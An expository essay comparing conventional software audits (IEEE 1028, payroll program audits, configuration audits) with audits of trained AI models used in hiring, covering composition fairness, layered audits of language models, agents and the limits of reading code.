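# Auditing AI algorithms and auditing software products: how they differ

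## What an audit is and how conventional software is audited

An audit is an examination of a stated object against stated criteria. The auditor, who is independent of the people who made the object, gathers evidence and reports the findings. Accountants have audited company books this way since the nineteenth century. In the 1960s they began to audit the computer programs that keep the books as well, and engineers audit software of every kind. A software audit is an independent check of whether software products or processes conform to specifications, standards, contracts or other criteria.

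An algorithm audit examines the behaviour of an algorithm, a procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The algorithms that worry people most today rank job applicants, score borrowers and answer questions. They learned to do this from data, without a programmer writing down the rules. Many of the tools and methods of software auditing depend on written rules, so a comparison of the two kinds of audit has to start with them.

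### The five parts of an audit

The object of an audit is what the auditor examines, such as a program, documents or a way of working. The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor judges it. Evidence is what the auditor collects to support the judgement, such as test results, records and interviews. The auditor has to be independent of the makers, and the law partly determines how independent. The report records the findings for people who did not take part in the audit.

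Readers of an audit need to know exactly what it examined. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Internal Revenue Service Has Appropriate Processes to Accept Modernization Program Software* (2005) is a software audit that examined how the US tax agency took delivery of source code from contractors. As the title states, it found the agency's processes appropriate. That finding is not a verdict on the programs themselves, because an agency can have a sound process for accepting code and still accept a program that miscalculates someone's tax.

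People sometimes confuse audits with evaluation, assurance and certification. An evaluation measures what a system does, such as how many of 100 test questions a program answers correctly. A result of 92 becomes evidence in an audit only once someone has said what score the program needs. Assurance is justified confidence, given to people who rely on a system, that a claim about it is true. NASA's *Audit Reports*, part of the US space agency's software handbook, says that software assurance aims to provide confidence that the software works as intended, and that audits are a common tool for doing this. Certification is a formal declaration by a recognised body that an object meets a standard. The body usually relies on an audit, but many audits produce a list of faults and no certificate.

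In peer review, the author's colleagues judge the technical quality of the work. Auditors come from outside and judge compliance, so a clumsily written program can pass an audit if it does everything its contract requires.

### The IEEE definitions

The engineering association IEEE (2008) defines management reviews, technical reviews, inspections, walk-throughs and audits in its standard 1028, and sets out procedures for each. In a management review, managers look at progress and decide what to do next. In a technical review, qualified staff judge whether the product suits its intended use. In an inspection, inspectors look for defects by a fixed procedure. In a walk-through, the author leads colleagues through the work and takes questions. The standard defines an audit as an independent examination of a software product or of one or more software processes "to assess compliance with specifications,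 standards, contractual agreements, or other criteria".

The standard uses "software product" in an unusual sense. Most of its 32 examples of products that an auditor might examine are documents, including contracts, installation plans, backup and recovery plans, disaster plans, user manuals, requests for proposals, customers' complaints and reports of earlier reviews. The list also includes data, test data and the media on which the supplier delivers the software. A good part of a software auditor's job is therefore reading documents about the code, written both before and after the code itself.

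The standard also defines five roles. An initiator, who may be a manager, a customer or an outsider, decides that an audit should take place and sets its scope and criteria. A lead auditor, free of bias and influence, plans the audit and runs the team. Auditors examine the products and recommend corrections, a recorder notes anomalies and decisions, and the audited organisation supplies the information the team requests.

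So the auditors do not choose the criteria. IEEE compares the standard to a subroutine, a piece of code that another program calls to do a particular job. The caller supplies the requirements and quality attributes, and the review returns a list of anomalies and actions to deal with. Other standards or local management determine whether an audit is necessary. IEEE has listed the standard as inactive since November 2019, but the arrangement is ordinary practice. NASA advises defining the criteria before a project starts, so that the team knows what it has to follow and the auditors look for evidence that it did. This arrangement works only if whoever requests the audit has criteria to give the auditors.

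### Following one requirement through a payroll program

A payroll program, for example, reads an employee's hours and rate of pay each week, calculates the gross pay, uses the tax authority's published table to find the income tax to withhold, subtracts that tax and prints the payment.

One requirement for this program is that it withhold the amount in the current table for the employee's pay and tax status. An auditor traces that requirement to the design document, which specifies how the program stores the table and which routine consults it, then to the routine's code, and finally to the test that runs the code on a known wage and compares the result with the printed table. Engineers call the ability to follow every requirement this way traceability. If a requirement has no test, nobody has checked it. The auditor also works backwards from the code to find behaviour that no requirement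 calls for, which in a payroll program may be an innocent leftover or may be a means of fraud.

Before a release, two configuration audits cover the whole chain. A configuration is the exact set of files, versions and documents that make up the release. The functional configuration audit checks whether the software meets its requirements. NASA's checklist for this audit includes comparing the code with the documented requirements, comparing the formal test documents with the test data, reviewing all approved changes, sampling the results of design reviews and confirming that all planned testing took place. The auditors may also rerun some of the tests. The physical configuration audit compares the product as built with its technical documentation. For the payroll program, the auditors would confirm that the files about to ship are the ones the documents describe, including this year's tax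 table rather than last year's.

Auditors can also examine the process used to develop and manage software. NASA keeps separate audit checklists for requirements, configuration management, peer reviews, defect tracking, testing and software retirement. The reasoning is that an organisation that handles requirements and changes carefully is less likely to ship a bad release next time. This is reasonable, but auditors are then inferring the product's quality rather than observing it.

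*Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968), an American Institute of Certified Public Accountants guide to auditing electronic data processing, as computing was then called, describes an audit of a payroll program almost identical to this one. The auditor picks some employees from each class that has its own calculation routine (hourly, salaried, on commission). For each employee, the auditor checks the rate of pay against the wage authorisation or union contract, the hours against the approved time sheets, and the tax withheld against the published withholding tables. The auditor then calculates gross and net pay by hand and compares the results with the printed payroll check.

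Hand-picked real cases can miss a particular mistake, since last month's payroll may contain no example of it. Auditors therefore also write test data, which are made-up transactions with answers worked out beforehand. Davis gives the example of a punched card that changes an employee's hourly rate. The program has to reject the card if the new rate is above $10, the old rate on the card disagrees with the file, the new rate equals the old one, the name is wrong or the date is invalid. These five conditions give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but Davis needs only six cards, one with no faults and one for each fault.

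Knowing the program's logic lets the auditor cut the number from 32 to six. When the new rate is above $10, the program prints an error message and makes no further tests, so the other fields cannot affect the result and cards that vary them are unnecessary. The auditor can learn this logic from the program's documentation.

### Is it still the same program?

A computer gives identical results each time it runs the same program on the same data, so a test result stays valid as long as the program doesn't change. Davis states that the auditor can draw conclusions about the year's processing "if and only if" the auditor is sure that the tested program is the one that did the processing. The two could differ because a dishonest programmer gave the auditor a clean copy, or because an honest one fixed a bug partway through the year without telling anyone.

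Davis gives several ways to check that the program tested is the one the client actually uses. The auditor can ask the program librarian for the operating copy without warning. The auditor can also ask the operators to leave the program in the machine after the regular run and feed in the test data immediately. Or the auditor can test a program and then supervise the run that produces the real figures. None of these methods covers the months before the auditor arrived, so for that period the auditor has to rely on the client's own controls over access and change.

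These controls mostly separate duties. The people who write programs should not operate the computer, and neither group should reconcile the totals. In larger installations a librarian holds the programs and files. Every change to a program needs an authorisation, which leaves a record that the auditor can inspect. Auditors call these general controls because they protect every program in the installation. Application controls, such as rejecting a pay rate above $10, apply to a single program or its procedures. An application control gives little protection without general controls, because anyone who can alter the program can remove it.

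Technology has changed completely since 1968, but auditors still worry that someone could have manipulated the data or modified the controls. *Fifty years of IT auditing*, a history in the Dutch professional journal Compact, describes auditors assessing automated controls against the general ones, above all change and test management and access security. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased the emphasis on internal controls at American companies, regulators kept asking auditors how they could be sure that no such tampering had occurred, a question that Compact says has troubled many of them.

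### Around the computer, then through it

According to van den Heuvel's *Evolution of IT auditing in a nutshell*, auditing before about 1840 meant verifying every transaction in detail. As companies grew, this became unworkable, so auditors turned to samples and then relied increasingly on the company's own internal controls. These are the procedures that catch errors, and if they are sound, the auditor can test fewer entries.

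When computers arrived, many auditors carried on as before, checking that the printouts agreed with the input documents. This was called auditing around the computer. Davis avoids the phrase because it suggests that the auditor may ignore the machine, but accepts the method for simple systems with detailed printouts. The auditor treats the program as a "black box" and infers what happens inside from known inputs and outputs. Davis acknowledges that this method misses errors that do not show up in the sampled output, as well as missing controls that none of the sampled transactions needed.

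In *A Simultaneous-Parallel Approach To Testing Computerized Systems*, Lainhart and Snyder are much more critical of auditing around the computer. The two auditors, who worked at the US General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government, considered it the cheapest, easiest and least effective method available. If a transaction goes in and nothing comes out, the auditor can see that the system lost or rejected it, but cannot tell where or why.

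Lainhart and Snyder were also dissatisfied with the test deck, a batch of made-up transactions like Davis's cards. It can test a program's controls thoroughly, but auditors normally ran it separately from the day's work, when the system had less traffic and operators took special care over "the auditor's run". An integrated test facility avoids this by mixing test transactions with live ones, but the software then needs blocks to stop it from issuing real payments to imaginary people. Adding such a facility to a working system apparently meant redesigning nearly all of it. Lainhart and Snyder proposed a compromise in which test and live transactions enter together, a small program separates them for processing, and another merges them again for output.

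Between 1964 and 1973, managers at the Equity Funding Corporation of America booked false insurance policies to inflate its profits. After a whistleblower exposed them, the auditors needed two years to confirm that the policies were fake. Checking one record against another offers little protection against fraud when the same people can produce both.

The shift to auditing systems took decades, and it was never complete. Compact dates the strong rise of system-based auditing to the 1990s and sees a partial swing back to analysing the data directly, now that the data are easier to get at and the tools are better. (Some of those tools use AI to flag odd entries in a ledger; AI as an auditor's instrument is a different subject from AI as the thing under audit.)

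The transition to computers was manageable because the rules stayed the same. Touche Ross' *Computer Controls and Audit, Management Summary Edition* (1973), an accounting firm's manual for its own staff, assures readers that although computers bring change, "they do not change the logic of information processing". This was true for payroll, where the program looked up the tax in the same table the clerk had used.

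### The audit study

Algorithm auditing also has roots outside accountancy, in the audit studies that social scientists run to find out whether employers or landlords discriminate. The researcher prepares pairs of applicants who match in education, experience and everything else that ought to count, but differ in one trait, such as race or sex. In some studies the applicants are trained testers who turn up in person. In others they exist only on paper, and a name signals the trait. For these, the researcher assigns the names to the applications at random, sends them to real vacancies, and counts the replies. Over enough vacancies, accidental differences between the applications average out, and the remaining gap in reply rates measures the effect of the trait.

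The best-known example is probably an experiment published in 2004 by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names drew about one callback for every ten sent, and those with typically Black names about one for every fifteen. Critics have pointed out that a name can also signal social class, so race may not have been the only trait that varied.

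All five parts of an audit are present, though in unfamiliar form. The object is the employers' behaviour, the criterion is equal treatment, and the evidence is a difference between two rates. The employers did not agree to the audit, open their files or explain their decisions. Davis's black-box auditor also worked from inputs and outputs, but had the tax table, which gives the right answer for each employee. There is no such table for job applicants, so the researcher compares two applicants who deserve the same answer, whatever that answer is. The finding is therefore statistical. A gap across a thousand vacancies is strong evidence about employers in general, but it provides very little evidence of why one firm turned down one person.

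### Training, and a program that nobody wrote

Suppose now that an employer receives far more applications than its recruiters can read, and wants software to rank them. Nobody can write down the rule for ranking them, but the employer has ten years of past applications, each with a record of whether the recruiters invited the applicant to an interview.

A developer turns each application into numbers and chooses a structure, a formula with adjustable parts. The simplest is a weighted sum:

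score = w₁ × (years of experience) + w₂ × (1 for a degree, 0 for none)

The adjustable numbers w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Training sets them, starting from arbitrary values, say 0.05 and 0.10. An applicant from the records with four years of experience and a degree then scores 0.05 × 4 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.30. The recruiters invited this applicant, which is recorded as a 1, so the score is too low by 0.70. Training then changes each weight by a small amount, here 0.01 × the error × the input that the weight multiplies. The weights become 0.078 and 0.107, and the same applicant now scores 0.419. Training repeats this for thousands of applications, many times over, until the scores match the old decisions about as well as the formula allows.

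Training produces a model, which is the structure together with its final weights. This one has two weights, and anyone can see what they do. Large models have billions of weights and pass their inputs through many layers of such sums, with further operations in between.

The employer runs each new application through the model and gives the recruiters a list ranked by score. An AI-enabled product like this also contains plenty of ordinary software to read the files, store the scores and display the list, and an auditor can trace requirements through that part just as in the payroll program. But an auditor who tries to trace a requirement such as "put the best applicants first" through the ranking model arrives at a file of numbers, the weights set by training. If past recruiters favoured graduates of one university, and the application data reveal the university, training will tend to shift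 the weights in favour of those graduates, even though nobody decided that it should. Touche Ross's reassurance does not apply here, because there was never a written logic to carry over from the clerks to the machine.

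## What is being audited: the model, the product or the organisation

When an employer ranks job applicants with a trained model, an auditor can examine five things: the learning procedure that set the weights, the data it learned from, the resulting model, the product that recruiters use, and the organisation that runs it. A payroll program has no learning procedure or training data, but it is still a product with an organisation behind it, and auditors have examined both for decades. People often say "auditing the algorithm" without specifying which of the five they mean, and a clean report on one is weak evidence about the others.

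### Five possible objects

The learning procedure is ordinary code. For the ranking model, it is the rule that changes each weight by 0.01 × the error × the input. An auditor can read this code, compare it with the design document and test it on made-up applications, as with the routine that looks up income tax. The auditor can also establish that the procedure is designed to reproduce the recruiters' past decisions rather than to find people who will do the job well. But the auditor cannot determine the final weights from the code alone, because the same procedure produces different weights from different records.

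An auditor can use the training data to count how many applicants come from each group, how many fields are blank, and how often recruiters invited men and women with similar experience. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) says that auditors can check a dataset for completeness and consistency without knowing how it will be used, although this is expensive and technically difficult for very large datasets. If the employer's records contain almost nobody over 50, the auditor can expect trouble but cannot say what kind. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) points out that measuring a dataset's fairness does not measure the fairness of a system trained on it. Mökander and colleagues even mention cases where biased data helped a model to recognise bias and, with further training on human feedback, to avoid it.

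An auditor who has the trained model can run thousands of applications through it and see how the scores change when only the name changes. This is strong evidence of how the model scores applications like the ones tested. It does not show what happens to the applicants, because the model outputs only a score, such as 0.419, and someone has to decide how to use it.

The product includes that decision. It consists of the model, the software that reads the files, the cut-off score, the list on the screen and the instructions to recruiters. Here the auditor can compare the people who applied with those who got interviews, the outcome applicants care about. But the comparison may not show how that outcome came about. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, a guest post on the OECD's AI website, describes an employer whose tool gives unequal results and who then adjusts the scores by group until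 the results look balanced. An audit of outcomes, like the one New York City requires for hiring tools, would raise no concern, even though the federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting scores by protected characteristics.

An auditor of the organisation can find out who chose the cut-off, who checks the results and what happens when an applicant complains. This is similar to NASA's process audits for software, and certification of management systems relies on the same kind of evidence. They all share the weakness that a good procedure may not work. For example, an employer might require a recruiter to review a sample of rejected applications every month, and the recruiter might do every review but always agree with the software.

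### When the model passes and the product fails

Suppose an auditor runs the ranking model on 100 applicants under 40 and 100 applicants over 40, with equal average scores as the criterion. Both groups average 0.50, so the model passes. But the older applicants' scores are clustered closer to the average, and the employer sets the cut-off at 0.80 because its recruiters are short of time. Twenty of the younger applicants clear it and only eight of the older ones. With the same model that passed the audit, the older group's success rate is 40% of the younger group's, far below the 80% that practitioners often use as a rule of thumb, as Rismani and colleagues note. An auditor who examined only the model could not have foreseen this without knowing the cut-off, which the employer may choose after the audit and later change.

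The screen can cause trouble too. Suppose 300 people apply, the recruiter sees only the top ten, and the applicants ranked 8th to 15th all have the same score. The model may be right to score these eight people equally, but only three of them fit on the list. If the software breaks ties by time of arrival, the recruiter sees the three who applied first and not the other five. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives a similar example, in which a company considers candidates in order and people with friends at the company hear about the job first. The tie-breaking rule is a line of conventional code, and a conventional software auditor could find it easily. Whether the auditor would object depends on whether anyone had written a requirement about ties.

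Dwork and Ilvento also prove a more general result. They call a system fair if people who are similarly suited to something have similar chances of getting it. Imagine that a job advertiser and a grocery delivery company compete for one slot on a web page, and that two people who are equally suited to the job visit the page. The job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.5. The grocery company bids for the first person with probability 0.6 and for the second with probability 0.2, because the first is likelier to want groceries delivered. If the grocery company wins whenever both bid, the chances of seeing the job advertisement are:

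first person: (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.20

second person: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40

Each advertiser is fair by itself, but the second person is twice as likely to learn about the job. Dwork and Ilvento show that this can happen with almost any two competing tasks, whatever the rule for choosing a winner when both bid.

A model can also fail an audit because of a fault that does no harm in the product. Suppose training has left the ranking model with a large w₂, the weight for having a degree. An auditor who tests it for a job that needs no degree would fail it for favouring graduates. But if the employer uses it only to hire pharmacists, who all have degrees, w₂ adds the same amount to every score and cannot affect the ranking. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that auditors cannot safely pass or fail a whole system by testing only its components.

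### Auditing how the parts fit together

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the literature on AI audits that examine system integration, the engineering term for joining components into a working whole. In November 2024, they searched six databases for papers that mention auditing close to words such as "algorithm" or "machine learning", because AI auditors do not use the term "system integration audit" consistently. They added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. Removing duplicates and retracted papers left about 2,800. Reviewers voted on each title and abstract, then on the full texts, and kept 58 documents.

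Davis and colleagues found that these audits examine three sites of integration. Inter-component sites are where parts of one system meet, as when the software that reads a CV passes the years of experience to the ranking model. An error there, such as reading "2015–2019" as one year, can make a good model produce a wrong score. System-environment sites are where the system meets the people and institutions around it, such as a recruiter who trusts the ranked list too much. Multi-system sites are where one AI system feeds another, as when a commercial language model summarises applications and a separate model ranks the summaries.

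Of the 58 documents, 65.5% only propose or conceptualise an audit rather than apply an existing method. Some that do carry out an audit measure the wrong thing. For example, Davis and colleagues cite a study that sets out to audit systems for classifying skin cancer but reports only measures of the models, such as sensitivity (the share of real cancers that the model catches). Because the search ended in 2024, the review probably understates what auditors do now, especially with general-purpose models.

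There are also few measures for the full system. Rismani and colleagues, cited by Davis and colleagues, collected 791 measures of ethical qualities, such as fairness and privacy, from 257 papers. Of these, 57.3% target the model and only about 3% the full system. Most of the full-system measures concern sustainability, such as total energy use, so they are less useful for hiring. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a component to a harm users experienced.

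### The comparison with aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within minutes of takeoff, one in 2018 and the other in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, control software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Davis and colleagues attribute the accidents largely to two failures of integration: Boeing put updated control software into service without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in countering its errors. An auditor who compared the software with its specification might well have passed it.

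Aerospace has had integration audits since the 1960s, and they are now mandatory for all aircraft. According to Davis and colleagues, these audits meet three conditions. The auditors are external and independent. They follow a systematic, traceable process set by a standard or certification scheme. The evidence comes from tests at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. The 58 AI documents meet the last condition, but only because the reviewers selected them for it. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification, and nearly three quarters use an internal approach.

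The 737 MAX is a good comparison, but it shows that the gap between a component and the system it belongs to is an old problem in software auditing, not one specific to AI. The failure involved conventional software and happened in the industry with the strictest integration audits. Such accidents are rare there, as Davis and colleagues say, presumably because of the audits. With AI, companies can now buy a very capable component and connect it to almost anything in an afternoon, without any of the safeguards that aerospace built up over sixty years.

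### Is the model the wrong thing to audit?

Some people go further and argue that the model is the wrong unit to audit. The best-known version of the core argument is in *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), an essay about safety in general rather than audits.

The first premise is that the criteria that matter concern effects on people. A low number in a file matters to people because of its effects, such as losing a job. This premise seems right for most audits, but not all, since a buyer may only want to know whether a model is as accurate as its seller promised.

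The next premise is that effects depend on context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that the same humanoid robot poses quite different risks in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it has to limit its force around frail people, while in the factory the main need may be a way to disable it before maintenance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions, counting sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text as harmful whatever anyone does with them.

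The next premise is that the model lacks context. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which trick readers into opening a malicious link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A model could refuse to write such emails only by refusing ordinary ones too. The ranking model also lacks context, because its inputs include neither the cut-off nor the length of the recruiter's list. But an auditor could supply this context by testing the model at the cut-off the employer uses. The missing context therefore limits what the model can prevent more than what an auditor can discover.

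The last premise is the one that Dwork and Ilvento proved: good parts can make a bad whole, and bad parts a good one.

Together these premises support the conclusion that an audit of the model alone cannot settle whether a product treats people acceptably. They do not imply that auditing models is pointless, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that it is. Their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to problems like bias. In a short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

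### Faults that start upstream

The main reason to audit models anyway is that many products now share them. Developers train general-purpose models for a wide range of tasks, and other companies build these models into their own products. If a model used by 1,000 employers has a fault, 1,000 product audits may each find only a symptom or miss the fault entirely, while one audit of the model could find the cause. Mökander and colleagues give the example of commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. After researchers published evidence that the programs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, all the providers quickly improved their programs.

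In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten language models a job vacancy and two worker profiles and asked which worker to call back. As in earlier résumé experiments, they changed the name and graduation date on one profile to signal race, sex and age, which gave eight versions of each case. They ran every version 20 times, reversing the order of the profiles in half of the runs. With ten cases for each of 76 occupations, this came to 121,600 decisions per model.

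Bone and colleagues ran the experiment on two versions of each model. A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers its developer wants. Compared with the base models, the post-trained ones were better at choosing workers whose skills and experience matched the vacancy, but 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. For one family of models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, they traced the age bias to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. An auditor who saw only an employer's product could not have traced the bias to that stage. The same stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing well-matched workers, so the developer cannot simply skip it without losing that improvement.

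The experiment also reveals a fault that an auditor can find only by comparing many models. Post-training made the models' decisions more alike, and the share of applicants whom all the models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on race, sex and age. An applicant rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if the software there makes the same choice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes are strongly correlated, and warns of the same risk in hiring. The fault lies in the market rather than in any of the five objects. The models that Bone and colleagues tested were small enough to run on a single chip, and real recruiters rarely choose between just two people, so the exact rates may not carry over to real hiring.

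Upstream audits are also hard to do well. A car industry standard allows engineers to analyse a component independently of its use, as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues, who tried this with an electric motor, report that it is difficult. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle, or some other arrangement, and considering them all was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

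Responsibility is also divided awkwardly. The employer answers to the applicants, but may have little control over the model inside the product and no way to inspect it, and the provider can update the model at any time. Davis and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act leaves unclear how much a downstream company can modify a model before taking on its own legal obligations. They also describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. An audit of Belo's product the week before might have found nothing wrong, but the loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form.

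### Governance, model and application audits

If auditing the model or the product alone is not enough, the obvious answer is to audit both, along with the organisations behind them. Mökander and colleagues propose three layers of audit for large language models.

A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. The auditors review its management and quality systems, assemble a dated record of how it designed, trained and tested the model, and identify who is responsible for what. This helps against risks such as leaks of personal data, where careful handling of the training data matters a lot. But an auditor cannot predict from a company's procedures everything that will happen once its model is in use.

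A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least its performance, its robustness to unexpected inputs, how easily someone could extract training data from it, and its truthfulness. They chose these qualities because they matter ethically, carry over to the products built on the model, and can be tested with existing tools. Discrimination fits these criteria poorly because what counts as unjust depends on the situation and the jurisdiction. A model auditor can find some of its causes, such as historical injustice reflected in the training data, but cannot say much about whether a given product discriminates.

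An application audit examines a product built on the model. One part checks that the product's purpose is legal and within the uses the model's developer intended. The other part studies the product's effects on users and other people, before release and continuously afterwards. These effects can be indirect and slow, which makes them hard to trace.

Auditors at each layer are meant to use the findings from the others. If a model audit finds that a language model handles foreign qualifications badly, the application auditor should check whether the hiring product accounts for this, and the results should go back to the developer. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) still uses the same three scopes, and adds that auditors may need access to several companies, because companies that deploy a product often rely on someone else's model.

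The job-application example shows a gap in this approach. The governance audit covers the model's developer, but the person who set the cut-off at 0.80 works for the employer. Mökander and colleagues also considered governance audits for downstream companies, but thought them difficult to implement because there are so many such companies. They would make governance and model audits obligatory for developers and use application audits more selectively. This is understandable, since a handful of developers are easier to audit than thousands of employers, but it means the decisions closest to the applicant might get the least scrutiny.

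### Agents and the edge of the system

All of this assumes that an auditor can define the scope of what is being audited, even if that scope is broad. This is harder with AI agents, which are systems in which a model chooses its own next steps, such as searching the web, running code or passing work to another model.

Suppose the employer replaces its ranking tool with an agent. For one applicant, the agent reads the CV and writes a summary. For the next, it also looks up an unfamiliar university, asks a second model to translate a certificate, and writes a short program to compare dates. In a physical configuration audit, the auditor checks the product against a list of files and versions that exists before the release. The agent's list of components is created during the run and differs between applicants. Some components, such as the search engine, belong to companies that know nothing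 about the employer.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that audits at a single point in time cannot keep up with systems that call tools, start new copies of themselves and behave differently from one run to the next. They propose breaking each claim about a system into checks that software can run continuously, recording whether each check passes or fails, and combining the results for the claim, then the system, the organisation and the wider ecosystem. They took the idea from cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring. They illustrated the method by applying it to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, using the Australian government's AI guardrails as the criteria. They also gave the method a good grade on a benchmark they created themselves, which is weak evidence of its quality.

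Continuous checks would help an auditor see what an agent did. But passing every check doesn't establish that the agent is fair, because, as Dwork and Ilvento showed, a system can be unfair even when each of its components passes. Someone still has to test the agent from end to end on whole applications.

Perhaps the best an auditor can do for now is define the audit's scope by what the agent may do rather than what it consists of. The employer can fix in advance which tools and models the agent may call and which actions need a person's approval, and the auditor can check that the permissions work and that the agent's logs are complete. This resembles the general controls of the 1960s, which protected every program in an installation without describing any of them. These checks would still miss some failures. For example, the agent might search for an applicant's name and find a news story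 about a criminal with the same name. The applicant could then be denied an interview even though every tool worked correctly and stayed within its permissions.

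## Why reading the code does not settle how a model behaves

A payroll auditor can read the code that withholds income tax and work out what it will do for any employee. The obvious way to audit any other algorithm is to get its code and do the same. US regulators once required something close to this. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were booking flights through SABRE, a reservation system owned by American Airlines. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered the operators of reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to sort flights and how much weight each one had.

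Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) tell this story in *Auditing Algorithms*, a paper on how outsiders could detect discrimination by internet platforms. They call this method a code audit, and they doubt that it would work on a modern platform. (Their other four designs all study a platform from the outside.)

### The argument against the code audit

Their argument has three premises:

1. Programmers rarely write harmful behaviour into the code as a rule.
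2. Nobody can predict what a large system will do just by reading it.
3. The harm may come from the algorithm and its data together, and be invisible in the algorithm alone.

To illustrate the first premise, they made up a line of code that no auditor should expect to find:

`if ($race = NOT_CAUCASIAN) then { illegal_discrimination() };`

(In many programming languages a single equals sign sets a value instead of comparing two, so this program would discriminate against everybody. A code reviewer would catch that.)

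Their example for the second premise is Reddit, a discussion site that had published most of its code. In 2013, expert programmers disagreed sharply in public about what one part of the ranking algorithm did, although they could all read it. People eventually tested the algorithm by feeding data into it and looking at the results.

Sandvig and colleagues argue that if an algorithm applies a formula with many variables, it is virtually impossible to predict what it will do without plugging in a value for each one. Such an algorithm may misbehave only with a particular set of data.

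### Rules that somebody did write

The first premise has some serious exceptions. American Airlines' president told Congress that the airline built SABRE to favour its own flights. Sandvig and colleagues describe what appear to be hard-coded rules that put Google's own services at the top of some search results, after the company had said publicly that it would never use such rules. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, a rule very close to the imaginary line of code.

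An auditor with the code could have found an age limit like that in minutes, but people found it without the code. A rejected applicant to iTutorGroup applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview, and the evidence against Google came from running searches. So the premise is too strong, but this adds little to the case for auditing code, because crude rules are also the easiest kind to find by testing.

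A written rule can also look sensible and still make software discard important data. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that processed ozone readings from a NASA satellite launched in 1978. Its programmers had told it to leave out readings far from the expected values, which is a common way to deal with faulty sensors. A reviewer would have found that the code did what they intended. But the rule also made the software leave out the dramatic loss of ozone over Antarctica, which British scientists on the ground reported in 1985.

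### Models small enough to read

The second premise applies to large systems, but many models are small. The ranking model, for example, has only two weights, 0.078 for each year of experience and 0.107 for a degree. Anyone can see from these that a degree is worth about 16 months of experience and that nobody loses points for having worked longer. Lenders have long used scorecards like this, with a dozen or so lines. A small decision tree, which sorts people by yes-or-no questions, is just as easy to read. A tree with three questions on each path has at most 2³ = 8 outcomes, so an auditor can check them all, but a tree with 20 could have 2²⁰, or about a million.

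Even so, the third premise applies to models that anyone can read. Suppose a scorecard deducts five points for an employment gap. The auditor can see the deduction, but needs the applicants' records to find out that most of the people who lose those points are women returning from maternity leave.

Some networks too complicated to read can be checked by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property for every input in a given range. In one common kind of network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Each unit therefore has two states, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 90 zeros. Verification programs can rule out most of these without trying them one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of networks of this size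 from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. One property was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the network never outputs "clear of conflict".

A mathematical proof that a model has a certain property gives an auditor more certainty than any amount of testing can. But such proofs are hard to produce for large language models, which have billions of weights, and the auditor also has to write the property as a formula. That is feasible for "straight ahead and approaching", which a few numbers can define, but nobody has a formula for "the best applicants".

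### Bugs in the training code

Code review is more useful for the ordinary software around a model. Suppose the program that prepares job applications for training enters 0 whenever an applicant leaves the experience box blank. The model then learns from records in which a surgeon who skipped the box looks like a beginner. A reviewer could find this error by reading a single line of code.

Some bugs are hard to find without reading the code. If a programming mistake puts the same applicants into both the training records and the records set aside for testing, the model will look more accurate than it is. An auditor who relies on the test results has no reason to suspect the mistake, because the fault is in the test itself.

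### Reading the weights

Sandvig and colleagues wrote about code, but a trained model's behaviour comes from its weights. Interpretability researchers try to understand those weights by working out what the parts of the network do. If they succeeded completely, an auditor could inspect a model much as Davis's auditors inspected a payroll program.

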